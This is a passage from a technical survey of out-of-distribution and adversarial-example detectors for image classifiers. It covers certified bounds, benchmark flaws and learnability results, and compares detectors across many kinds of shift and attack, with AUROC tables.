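Suppose the inputs are $(0.5, 0.2, 0.8)$, the weights are $(2, -3, 1)$ and the bias is $-0.4$. The unit's value is $1.0 - 0.6 + 0.8 - 0.4 = 0.8$. If each input can change by at most $\epsilon = 0.1$, the value can change by at most $0.1 \times (2+3+1) = 0.6$, so it stays between 0.2 and 1.4. The inputs $(0.6, 0.1, 0.9)$ reach the upper limit.

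The next layer starts from these ranges, and so on up to the logits. If all ten logits of an outlier stay between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, no class can get a probability above

$$\frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5}+9e^{-0.5}} \approx 23\%,$$

whatever the attacker does within the budget.

The bounds get looser from layer to layer because the method does not track how the units depend on each other. If a later unit subtracts the value above from a copy of itself, the result is always zero, but the method bounds it only between $-1.2$ and $1.2$. In a large ordinary network, the ranges soon become too wide to be useful, so the network has to be trained to have weights that keep them narrow.

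GOOD, which Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein introduced in 2020, minimises an upper bound on the network's confidence around each auxiliary outlier. For CIFAR-10, the bound covers changes of up to 0.01, or under 3 brightness steps. Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images was about 90%, close to that of an ordinary network of similar design. Larger networks reach about 95% but are much harder to certify. The same researchers later concluded that the method was hard to train and limited accuracy considerably.

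That later work introduced ProoD, which gives the two tasks to separate networks. A standard network computes the class probabilities $p_k(x)$, and a small certified one estimates the probability $q(x)$ that the image is in-distribution. ProoD combines them:

$$\hat p_k(x) = q(x)\,p_k(x) + \frac{1-q(x)}{K}$$

If the interval bounds guarantee that $q$ stays below 0.3 around an outlier, then with ten classes the confidence can't exceed $0.3 + 0.7/10 = 37\%$, even if the standard network gives one class a probability of 100%. The second term, $0.7/10$ here, is the same for every class, so adding it never changes which class the classifier predicts. This is why ProoD could keep an accuracy of about 95% on CIFAR-10.

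The guarantee helps only if the small network recognises the outlier as abnormal in the first place. The network will probably do this more easily for noise or house numbers than for new classes that resemble the old ones. A certificate for changes of 3 brightness steps does not cover changes of 8.

### Attackers with less knowledge

An attacker who knows about the detector still needs skill to defeat it. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) argued that no automatic tool could replace an expert who studies the defence. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this work on defences for image classifiers. One of their agents broke 75% of simplified, textbook-style defences but only 13% of those in researchers' original code. Newer models can probably break more, so a lack of expertise is becoming less of an obstacle for attackers.

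Some recent detectors still haven't been tested against an expert who tries to evade them. Krakover and colleagues' CLIP-based detector from 2026, for example, got its high scores against attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

Some attackers know only part of the system, and how much this protects it depends on what they don't know. Carlini and Wagner had attackers train a substitute on different images, then tried the resulting attacks on the real system. When the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector of Metzen and colleagues, 84% of the attacks got past both, and 98% did when the changes to the images were 28% larger. Dropout gave even less protection, with 90% of attacks getting through, or 98% when the changes were 15% larger.

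Keeping the classifier itself secret helps more. When Kaya and colleagues built their attack on one ResNet-50 and used it against another, the share of images that fooled the classifier fell from 97% to 46%. The attack was also easier to detect. In the layer where detection worked best, a test caught 84% of batches of 100 images, compared with 3% when the attacker had the real network, but it caught only 19% of batches of 50.

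A success rate of 46% is still dangerous if the attacker can try more than once. With five independent attempts, the chance that at least one fools the classifier is over 95%, and five images are too few for a batch test. A private classifier with a detector is therefore most useful against attackers who get few attempts or who need many images to succeed. An attacker who sends many queries to learn more about the system may set off the detectors that look for series of near-copies.

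## What the benchmark scores measure

Scores on OOD benchmarks can mislead even when nobody attacks the detector. An AUROC of 93% is measured on one network with a particular set of abnormal images, and the same detector may do much worse if either changes.

### How researchers arrive at a score

Many papers now use OpenOOD, a public benchmark from 2022 that fixes the datasets so that readers can compare results across papers. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, list the datasets in version 1.5 for two common choices of normal data:

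| Normal data | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets | Validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | species, textures, OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | OpenImage-O |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, house numbers, textures, places | TinyImageNet |

Researchers then produce a score in five steps:

1. Take a classifier trained on the normal data.
2. Compute what the detector needs from the training images, such as the class means.
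3. Choose any constants, such as ReAct's clipping limit, by trying several values on the validation set and keeping the best.
4. Run the detector on normal test images and on each OOD test set, and compute the AUROC for each set separately.
5. Average the results within the near group and within the far group.

Each validation set comes from a dataset that is also one of the test sets, as Lee and Kang point out, so the tuning isn't entirely blind. These are OpenOOD's AUROC figures for five detectors on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

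| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Maximum logit | 76.5% | 89.6% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| KNN | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ViM | 72.1% | 92.7% |

ViM is the best of the five methods on far-OOD images and the second worst on near-OOD images, so the overall winner depends on how the scores are averaged. Averaged over the five datasets, ViM scores 84.4% and the maximum logit scores 84.3%. If the near and far groups count equally, the maximum logit scores 83.0% and ViM scores 82.4%.

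The line between near and far is also somewhat arbitrary. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) used CLIP to measure how far OOD datasets lie from the training data, and found three groups instead of two for small datasets such as CIFAR-100. Images of house numbers were in the middle group for CIFAR-10 but in the far group for TinyImageNet. The grouping also changed which detectors ranked first. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, eight detectors tied for first place in OpenOOD's far group, but with three groups, one detector led in the middle group and two others led in the far group.

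### Familiar objects in the OOD test sets

In 2023, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein showed that OOD test sets commonly used with ImageNet contained images of objects from ImageNet's own classes. A detector that correctly accepts such an image is marked wrong.

Suppose a fifth of the images in an OOD test set actually show normal classes. A perfect detector can't distinguish these images from the normal ones, so it gives them a higher OOD score than a normal image only half of the time. Its AUROC is therefore $0.8 \times 100\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 90\%$. Its FPR95 is 19%, because 95% of the mislabelled fifth are accepted as normal. A detector could beat these figures only by using something other than the class, such as the style of the photographs, and it would then rank above the perfect detector on the benchmark.

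The three researchers built NINCO as a replacement and checked its images by hand. Cleaner test sets solve this problem, but they don't make a detector's score on one network valid for others.

### Different networks, different rankings

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, using eight sets of abnormal images. All the versions learned from ImageNet and differed only in how they were trained. Some were trained on attacked images, others on blended or otherwise altered photographs, and some with a newer training recipe.

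Here, the OOD detection AUROC averaged over all detectors rose with classifier accuracy only up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 recipe. Above that it fell slightly, though the correlation was very weak ($-0.08$). This differs from what researchers often assume, which is that a more accurate classifier makes OOD detection easier.

The kind of abnormal image, from near-OOD photographs to synthetic patterns, explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The particular pairing of network and detector explained another 21%, far more than either did alone. Many detectors that edit features, including ReAct and ASH, had their best or nearly best results with the original training recipe, which their builders had probably used to develop them. Newer recipes often blend training images, which compresses the features and narrows the range of the top logits. ReAct relies on detecting unusually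 large features, so it performs worse when training changes what counts as large. The Gram matrix detector depends less on feature size. It lost an average of only 1.7 points compared with the original recipe and had the second-best average rank of all 21 detectors.

Results in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) already showed that the ranking of detection methods can depend on how the network was trained. GradNorm did better than ViM on a network trained with added noise, but worse on one trained with automatically chosen image changes.

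Changing the architecture can have an even larger effect. Lee and Kang tested the energy score on 11 ImageNet networks, and its average AUROC ranged from 52.5%, close to guessing, to 90.4%. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that with VGG-13, an older convolutional network, the maximum logit and the energy score did best on near-OOD images. Distance-based scores caught up as the images became less similar to the training data. On vision transformers, the best detectors were mostly ones that measure how badly a few principal directions reconstruct the features.

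An operator therefore needs a way to choose a detector for a particular network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict a shortlist of detectors from eight measurements of the trained network, such as how tightly the features of each class cluster. They trained the predictor on VGG-13 networks and used it to choose detectors for ResNet-18 networks, without any OOD images for the latter. It cut the average loss from a wrong choice by 55% to 80% compared with using the best single detector throughout. But on 47 ImageNet networks, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well as the predicted one.

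### Recognising the dataset instead of the novelty

Some detectors learn weights from OOD examples, as the 2018 Mahalanobis detector does for its layers. Researchers usually test such a detector on new images from the same OOD dataset. This rules out memorisation of individual images as the reason for a good score, but the detector may still have learned to recognise the dataset. If all the OOD examples are close-ups of textures, a rule that recognises close-ups will pass the test but be useless for detecting unknown animals.

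Lee and Kang measured how much this matters by holding out whole datasets. For each OOD dataset $t$, they compared two protocols:

1. They split the normal test images into halves $A$ and $B$, and split every OOD dataset in half as well.
2. In the usual protocol, the detector learns from $A$ and the first half of $t$. They then measure its AUROC on $B$ and the second half of $t$.
3. In the hold-out protocol, the detector learns from $A$ and the first halves of all the other OOD datasets, but sees nothing from $t$. They measure its AUROC on the same images as before.
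4. They subtract the second AUROC from the first and average the difference over all the datasets. They call the result the inflation.

They also needed a reference score that nobody had tuned, so that they could tell how much any fitting gained. For this they introduced VarRatio:

$$a_{\text{VR}}(x) = \log \min_c d_c(x) - \log \operatorname{Var}_c d_c(x)$$

Here $d_c$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $c$, computed, as in Mahalanobis++, from features scaled to length one. The variance measures how much these distances differ across classes. Suppose a normal image has distances of 4, 10, 12 and 14 to four classes, and an OOD image has distances of 4, 5, 5 and 6. Mahalanobis++ gives both images the same score because their nearest classes are equally far away. But the normal image has a variance of 14 and a VarRatio of $-1.25$, while the OOD image is almost as close to the other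 classes as to its nearest one, so its variance is only 0.5 and its VarRatio is $2.08$.

VarRatio has no constant to choose. Multiplying all the distances by the same number adds the same amount to every score without changing their ranking. VarRatio had a higher average AUROC than Mahalanobis++ on 16 of 17 networks, so it isn't an artificially weak reference method.

The table shows average AUROC over 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 networks. The detector subtracts the variance, weighted by the single constant, from the nearest distance. The 13 summary numbers include the nearest distance, the energy and the gap between the top two logits.

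| What the detector learns | ImageNet, usual | ImageNet, hold-out | CIFAR-100, usual | CIFAR-100, hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
| One constant, from OpenOOD's validation set | 89.40% | 89.41% | 80.74% | 80.73% |
| One constant, from the tested dataset | 89.91% | 89.39% | 82.28% | 80.75% |
| Weights for 13 summary numbers | 92.09% | 90.15% | 85.23% | 80.42% |
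| Neural network on the same 13 numbers | 93.37% | 89.84% | 87.62% | 79.77% |
| Linear fit on all the features | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |

Under the usual protocol, the linear fit appeared to beat VarRatio by 9.8 points on ImageNet and 13.7 on CIFAR-100. Under the hold-out protocol, where the tested dataset was new to the linear fit, it beat VarRatio by only 2.5 points on ImageNet and trailed it by 6.1 on CIFAR-100. The results differ even more between protocols when the threshold is set to accept 95% of normal images. With the hold-out protocol, the share of abnormal images that the linear fit missed rose from 5% to 35% on ImageNet and from 26% to 80% on CIFAR-100.

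The number of learned weights explains little of the effect. Lee and Kang increased it from 13 to 540,000 while keeping the same 13 inputs. The AUROC rose from 92.1% to 93.4% under the usual protocol and stayed close to 90% under the hold-out protocol. The effect depended more on whether the detector could tell which classes an image was close to. For example, images of house numbers might lie closest to a few classes, and a detector can learn which classes those are.

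To test this, Lee and Kang fitted a linear model to the distances to all the classes, once in their normal order and once sorted by size. Sorting keeps the same numbers but hides which class each belongs to. Sorting reduced the inflation from 8.3 points to 3.1 on ImageNet and from 16.8 to 6.8 on CIFAR-100.

For a linear fit, a formula predicts the inflation. Let $\Delta_t$ be the shift from the average features of normal images to those of dataset $t$, measured in standard deviations. The best linear rule for $t$ looks along $\Delta_t$, while a rule learned from the other datasets looks along their average shift. If $\theta_t$ is the angle between the two directions, the loss of separation is

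$$\|\Delta_t\|\,(1-\cos\theta_t).$$

If the shift is 3 standard deviations long, a cosine of 0.4 reduces the separation to 1.2 standard deviations and the AUROC from 98% to 80%. A cosine of 0.9 reduces the AUROC only to 97%. In the ImageNet experiments, the average cosine was 0.42 for inputs that reveal the classes and 0.91 for inputs that hide them. The formula ranked the measured inflations almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97.

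Choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's validation set did not inflate scores, and many post-hoc detectors need no more tuning than that. Lee and Kang also found that the inflation shrank as the detector learned from more OOD datasets, and it was still shrinking when they ran out of datasets. A much more varied collection might therefore make richer detectors worthwhile, but outlier exposure has had mixed results with millions of auxiliary photographs, which is a reason for doubt.

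### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, raise the more basic objection that distance-based and logit-based detectors don't measure what an operator wants to know, which is whether an image comes from a different distribution. Distance-based detectors measure whether the image's features are far from those of the training images, and logit-based detectors measure whether the classifier is uncertain which label to choose. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may label an airplane a dog with high confidence, because it has only learned what separates the two animals.

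In one experiment, a network trained to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks was given images of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7% for detecting the dogs.

On ImageNet, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both normal and OOD features to estimate the best result any feature-based detector could achieve. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD stayed below 95%. Ordinary detectors did worse because they also used irrelevant features. Keeping only the principal components that worked best for a given OOD dataset raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but components chosen for one dataset could make detection worse on another.

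A classifier's uncertainty can be a misleading sign of whether an image is OOD. Photographs that contain several ImageNet objects are normal, but classifiers are unsure about them, and logit-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%. Pictures of striped textures are OOD, but classifiers were as confident about them as about normal images.

According to Li and colleagues, the usual remedies do not solve the problem. They trained a network on images of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unknown" class. The network classified bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like the porcupines. Outlier exposure lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by more than 10 points on images with a changed appearance, because the training had made it give low-confidence predictions on too many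 images.

Generative models answer a different question too. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image $x$ is abnormal depend on

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{normal})},$$

and a model of the normal images supplies only the denominator. Suppose normal data follow a bell curve around 0 and OOD data one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal data flags values far from 0 on either side, for an AUROC of 86%. A badly wrong model, with its centre far to the left, flags large values only and reaches 92%.

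An indirect measure can still be useful, because the classifier's uncertainty is close to what an operator needs to measure to catch errors. Some detectors also measure something else. Krumpl and colleagues tested detectors separately on normal images that the classifier got right and on those it got wrong. The softmax score separated the correctly classified images from OOD ones with an AUROC of 90.7%, but the misclassified ones with only 67.7%, as expected of a score that reflects uncertainty. The Gram matrix detector reached 89.7% on both groups. It also did no better than chance at telling the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones, so it was clearly measuring something other than the classifier's uncertainty.

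Li and colleagues used a linear classifier as an upper limit for detectors, but it was trained on the same OOD dataset it was tested on, as in Lee and Kang's usual protocol. Part of its lead over real detectors therefore probably came from recognising the dataset, which makes the gap weaker evidence against them. The cases where even this classifier failed are still evidence against the detectors, except perhaps those that read earlier layers or use more than a linear rule.

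Li and colleagues recommend methods that estimate the probability that an image comes from a different distribution. Estimating this probability requires some idea of what abnormal images look like. An operator usually doesn't have one, so every practical detector depends on assumptions about abnormal images.

### What a detector has to assume

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended a result they had first published in 2022, that no algorithm can learn OOD detection without assumptions about the data. Let $D$ be a pair of distributions, one normal and one abnormal, and let $R_D(h)$ be the average error of detector $h$ on a mixture of the two. An algorithm $A$ receives $n$ normal images $S$ and no abnormal ones. Detection is learnable if some algorithm satisfies

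$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_h R_D(h)\big] \le \varepsilon(n), \qquad \varepsilon(n) \to 0,$$

for every pair $D$ under consideration. With enough normal images, its detector must come as close as one likes to the best available detector, whatever the abnormal images turn out to be.

Overlap between normal and abnormal images makes this impossible. Suppose a tenth of the normal dog photographs show huskies that could pass for wolves, and half of the images in use are abnormal. If all the abnormal images are wolves that look like huskies, flagging every image that could be either animal causes errors on 5% of all images, and accepting them causes errors on 50%. If the abnormal images are teapots instead, flagging the huskies still causes errors on 5% of all images, and accepting them causes none. The training photographs are the same in both cases, so an algorithm can't determine from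 them which rule to learn, no matter how many dog photographs it has.

Ruling out overlap isn't enough either, because any finite set of training images leaves gaps, and an image in a gap could be normal or abnormal. Fang and colleagues showed that, for standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap can be learned only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but one way to use it, memorising the training images and flagging everything else, would require a training set containing nearly every possible normal image.

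Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, worked out which further assumptions help. They also relaxed the definition, so that the number of training images needed may depend on the distribution and needn't have a limit known in advance:

| Assumption | Learnable in the relaxed sense? |
|---|---|
| Normal and abnormal images never overlap | No |
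| They are always more than a fixed distance apart | Yes |
| They never overlap, and the density of one of them changes only gradually | Yes |
| They never overlap, and the normal region is convex (it has no holes or dents) | No, in two or more dimensions |
| As in the previous row, and the normal images also have a density | Yes |

If the normal region also has a known maximum size, the second and third assumptions, but not the last, allow a limit on the number of training images that holds for every distribution.

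When normal and abnormal images are separated by a fixed distance, the algorithm accepts any image within that distance of some training image and flags the rest, much like KNN with a single neighbour. It never accepts an abnormal image, and its false alarms become rarer as the training images fill the normal region.

A distance-based detector needs unfamiliar images to lie far from the training images in the space where it measures distance. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the features of a suitably trained network may provide this separation, and those features often seem to do so for far-OOD images such as house numbers. But in the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, the dogs lay among the cats, so more photographs of cats would not have made the detector reliable.

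## Which shifts and attacks each family catches

A detector misses the abnormal images that don't fit its assumptions. Most papers test a detector on only one or two kinds of abnormal image, usually those its builders had in mind. Four comparisons from 2021 to 2024 each ran one set of detectors on several kinds of shift or attack, which makes it easier to tell what each family misses. None of the four used adaptive attacks, which are designed to evade the detector as well as fool the classifier. Such attacks have got past nearly every detector researchers have tried them on, so the attack results below are best cases.

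### Five kinds of abnormal image in BROAD

For the BROAD benchmark, Guille-Escuret and colleagues ran 17 detection scores on two ImageNet networks. One was a ResNet-50 and the other a vision transformer (ViT), a network that cuts an image into patches and relates them to each other. The twelve datasets cover five kinds of abnormal image:

- New classes: three collections of photographs, one of them of species.
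- Attacks: PGD with 40 steps, and AutoAttack. Each ran once against the ResNet-50 and once against the ViT, so each network also received attacks computed on the other.
- Computer-generated images: 25 per ImageNet class from BigGAN, an older image generator, and 25 from Stable Diffusion.
- Corruptions: blur, noise, snow and altered brightness at full strength.
- Several known classes: 2,000 photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, each with at least two ImageNet classes that fill much of the picture.

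None of the detectors trained on abnormal images. The Mahalanobis distance therefore had no learned layer weights, and the comparison includes one version for the last layer and another that averages all layers equally. SHE, a newer score, compares an image's features with a stored pattern for the predicted class. The table shows AUROC for the ViT, with the ResNet-50's average in the last column:

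| Score | New classes | Attacks | Generated | Corrupted | Several classes | Average | Average, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.6% | 58.5% | 64.8% | 78.6% | 71.9% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| Energy | 95.5% | 59.7% | 65.9% | 83.8% | 71.3% | 75.3% | 68.8% |
| GradNorm | 90.9% | 65.2% | 72.2% | 85.0% | 69.6% | 76.6% | 68.3% |
| DICE | 55.7% | 78.3% | 77.8% | 86.7% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% |
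| ViM | 95.8% | 56.9% | 61.0% | 79.8% | 68.5% | 72.4% | 66.8% |
| SHE | 91.0% | 72.2% | 67.2% | 82.4% | 60.9% | 74.7% | 71.9% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 97.4% | 74.8% | 69.0% | 83.3% | 63.4% | 77.6% | 62.2% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89.2% | 85.6% | 72.5% | 95.6% | 26.1% | 73.8% | 64.9% |
| Best ensemble for each network | 95.0% | 82.7% | 78.5% | 92.8% | 73.3% | 84.4% | 73.9% |

On the ViT, each of the 17 scores fell below 66% on at least one kind of image. ViM was excellent at detecting new classes but little better than guessing on attacks. The Mahalanobis distance over all layers did best on attacks and corruptions, but it got only 26.1% on pictures with several classes, which means it usually rated them as more normal than ordinary ImageNet photographs. Reversing the score would correct this but ruin detection of the other four kinds of image.

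COCO photographs also differ from ImageNet's in angle, distance and brightness. To check whether these differences mattered, Guille-Escuret and colleagues collected 2,000 COCO photographs that each contained only one of the selected classes. The softmax score's AUROC fell from 71.9% to 53.2%, so it had mostly responded to the extra objects. This makes sense because two objects in a photograph compete for the same probability.

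The choice of network mattered as much as the choice of detector. The last-layer Mahalanobis distance had the best average of any single score on the ViT and the third worst on the ResNet-50.

### What the averages hide

Results for single datasets differ even more. These are AUROC figures for the ResNet-50:

| Abnormal images | Energy | ViM | Mahalanobis, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 90.6% | 88.2% | 61.4% |
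| ImageNet-O | 41.8% | 68.5% | 83.7% |
| PGD against the ResNet-50 | 18.5% | 39.4% | 86.0% |
| PGD against the ViT | 59.4% | 54.3% | 46.8% |
| AutoAttack against the ResNet-50 | 84.5% | 82.9% | 81.1% |
| BigGAN images | 42.4% | 32.5% | 40.7% |
| Stable Diffusion images | 73.1% | 74.1% | 81.1% |
| Noise | 97.9% | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| Altered brightness | 75.8% | 72.8% | 74.0% |

The species set and ImageNet-O both contain new classes. But ImageNet-O consists of images chosen because a ResNet-50 classifies them with high confidence, and they got more normal energy scores than real ImageNet photographs. The energy score's average of about 60% on attacks also combines a very low result on PGD with a good one on AutoAttack.

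BigGAN was trained on ImageNet. The ResNet-50 classified 88.6% of BigGAN's images correctly, compared with 74.2% of the real photographs, so the generated images were unusually clear examples for this classifier. Twelve of the 17 detection scores performed below chance on them. Images from Stable Diffusion were harder to classify, with 47.4% accuracy, and easier to detect.

The scores also detected corruptions better when the corruptions reduced accuracy more. Noise cut the ResNet-50's accuracy to 5.7%, and nearly every score detected it. Altered brightness left accuracy at 55.6%, and no score reached 77%. The high averages for corruptions therefore come from severe damage, and are weak evidence of how the detectors would perform with light fog or a slightly different camera.

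### Combining several detectors

Since the scores fail on different images, Guille-Escuret and colleagues combined them. From a held-out set of 45,000 normal images, they took those that the classifier got right, collected their scores $s = (s_1, \dots, s_d)$ and fitted a mixture of ten Gaussians:

$$p(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} \pi_k\, \mathcal N(s;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k), \qquad a(x) = -\log p(s(x))$$

The ensemble flags an image if its combination of scores is rare. Suppose two scores each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on normal images, with a correlation of 0.9. An image with scores of 1.5 and 1.5 is ordinary, and its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean is 2.4. An image with scores of 1.5 and $-1.5$ has a squared distance of 45, so the ensemble flags it even though each score is common on its own.

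The selection method used no abnormal images. It removed scores that largely duplicated others on normal data, keeping the one among similar scores that best predicted the classifier's errors. On the ViT, the best ensemble used eight scores and averaged 84.4%, compared with 77.6% for the best single score. On the ResNet-50, the gain over SHE was only 1.9 points.

The eight-score ensemble took about 11.5 times as long as classification alone. A version with five fast scores took 1.25 times as long and still averaged 82.7%. Both stayed below 75% on pictures with several classes, which were among the hardest cases. An ensemble can't detect a difference that leaves all its scores unchanged.

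### Catching shifts and catching errors

A detector can recognise a shift correctly and still give the operator a useless alarm. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, judged every alarm twice, once as a report of a shift and once as a decision to discard the classifier's answer:

| Image | Classifier's answer | Alarm judged as shift detection | Alarm judged as error detection |
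|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | right | false alarm | false alarm |
| Familiar | wrong | false alarm | correct |
| Known class in fog | right | correct | false alarm |
| Known class in fog | wrong | correct | correct |
| New class | always wrong | correct | correct |

Suppose 800 of 1,000 images are clear and 200 are foggy. The classifier is right on 90% of the clear images and 60% of the foggy ones, so it makes 80 errors in each group. A perfect shift detector flags all 200 foggy images, which catches 80 of the 160 errors but also discards 120 correct answers. A perfect error detector flags all 160 errors and lets those 120 foggy images through. That is the right behavior if the operator cares about accuracy, but not if the aim is to detect the fog.

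In BROAD, detectors ranked much the same at detecting abnormal images as at detecting misclassified ones, for both attacks and corruptions. Guille-Escuret and colleagues suggest that neither task may need to be sacrificed for the other. But their error test for corruptions compares misclassified shifted images with correctly classified normal ones. It leaves out shifted images classified correctly and normal images classified wrongly, the two cases in which the tasks disagree, so similar rankings were to be expected.

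The scores differed widely in how well they predicted the classifier's errors on normal images. On the ViT, the softmax score reached an AUROC of 89.2%, the energy score 78.4%, and the Mahalanobis distance over all layers 54.9%. The Mahalanobis distance was nearly useless for finding these ordinary errors, although it was the best single score for detecting corruptions. An operator who wants to detect both probably needs two scores.

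### Three monitors on 79 datasets

Ferreira and colleagues tested three detectors, one each for the classifier's input, internal features and output. The first reconstructs the input image and flags it if the error is large. The second records the range of feature values on training images and flags values outside it. The third, ODIN, uses the classifier's output. The classifier was a LeNet, a small older network with about 100,000 parameters, trained on German traffic signs or CIFAR-10. The 79 datasets contained new classes, attacks, noise, changes of appearance, and images too damaged to show anything, as when a camera fails.

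They set all thresholds with normal data only and measured the result with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Here $TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of correct and false alarms, and $TN$ and $FN$ are the numbers of images that the detector rightly and wrongly let through. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect detector, 0 for guessing and $-1$ for one that is always wrong. These are some of the results for shift detection:

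| Normal images | Abnormal images | Reconstruction | Feature ranges | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German signs | Belgian signs | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | German signs | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM attack | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | Heavy fog | 0.47 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| German signs | Heavy fog | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| German signs | Heavy snow | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

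Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one. The reconstruction detector was a partial exception because it did well on snowy traffic signs, but it did worse than guessing on the same signs in fog.

The monitors also made the system perform worse on normal traffic signs. The classifier alone had a coefficient of 0.96. Adding a monitor that discarded suspicious answers lowered it to between 0.50 and 0.64, because many of the discarded answers were correct.

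The thresholds may explain much of this failure. In the test with Belgian signs, ODIN raised false alarms on 99% of the German ones. A detector that flags nearly everything has a coefficient near 0 even if its scores rank the images well, whereas its AUROC would reflect the ranking. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against the scores themselves, especially with such a small network. It is stronger evidence that normal data alone may not be enough to set the working threshold an operator needs.

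### Eight attack detectors on four datasets

Aldahdooh and colleagues retested eight attack detectors in the same environment for their 2021 review. Besides methods described earlier, they included one that checks for unnatural pixel statistics, and deep neural rejection (DNR), which trains extra classifiers on several layers and rejects images classified with low confidence. Their own method, SFAD, combines a similar set of classifiers with two further checks. For MagNet, they tested only the detector, without the step that repairs images.

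The table shows the share of successful attacks caught, averaged over 17 to 19 attack settings per dataset. The last column is for images that an attacker had rotated and shifted until the classifier was wrong:

| Detector | MNIST | House numbers | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | False alarms, CIFAR-10 | Rotated CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and dropout | 53% | 49% | 31% | 46% | 4% | 44% |
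| LID | 76% | 59% | 46% | 67% | 10% | 94% |
| Pixel statistics | 77% | 54% | 45% | 48% | 7% | 32% |
| Feature squeezing | 95% | 35% | 29% | 44% | 5% | 22% |
| MagNet | 79% | 40% | 1% | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| DNR | 67% | 34% | not run | 27% | 10% | 56% |
| SFAD | 90% | 50% | 35% | 52% | 11% | 93% |
| NIC | 99.8% | 86% | 100% | 79% | 10% | 49% |

Most detectors did much better on handwritten digits than on photographs. MagNet dropped the most, from 79% on MNIST to 1% on TinyImageNet. Aldahdooh and colleagues explain that MagNet needs large changes to the image to produce a noticeable reconstruction error, and attacks on photographs can be small.

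NIC has the highest averages, but its TinyImageNet result is somewhat suspicious. It caught every attack there in all 17 settings, yet it missed more than half of the mildest FGSM attacks on CIFAR-10. The perfect score could come from a difference in how the clean and attacked images were prepared, or from a real advantage on the larger network.

The ranking of detectors partly reverses on rotated images. Rotating an image adds no noise, so detectors that smooth or reconstruct the image have little to remove. LID and SFAD, which examine the classifier's features, caught more than 90% of rotated images on CIFAR-10.

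LID and the density detector trained on the same attack they were tested on, which gave them an advantage, but only in narrow conditions. On CIFAR-10, LID caught 94% of the images from one PGD attack computed on the classifier itself. When the attack was computed on a similar substitute network, LID caught only 3% of the images that still fooled the classifier, while feature squeezing's detection rate rose from 8% to 46%. This is probably because PGD pushes an image deep into the wrong class on the network it targets, which produces unusual features and a stable prediction, while on another network the image ends up closer to the decision boundary.

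In a similar case from BROAD, the all-layer Mahalanobis distance on the ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 86.0% for PGD images computed against that network and 46.8% for those computed against the ViT. Most of the ViT images didn't fool the ResNet-50, however, so they were less of a threat. Attackers who can't see inside the classifier have to transfer attacks from another model or query the classifier repeatedly, and tests that use only attacks computed with full access to it don't show how a detector handles either method.

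### Sixteen OOD detectors under attack

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, asked whether popular OOD detectors also catch attacks. They added attacked images to OpenOOD, which otherwise tests only natural shifts, and ran 16 of its post-hoc detectors. Three attacks were the familiar PGD, FGSM and DeepFool. The fourth was a digital patch, for which PGD could change the pixels inside one square region as much as it liked. The table shows AUROC for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

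| Detector | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool | Digital patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 4.1% | 70.5% | 60.8% | 22.2% |
| Energy | 0.1% | 74.4% | 63.8% | 10.6% |
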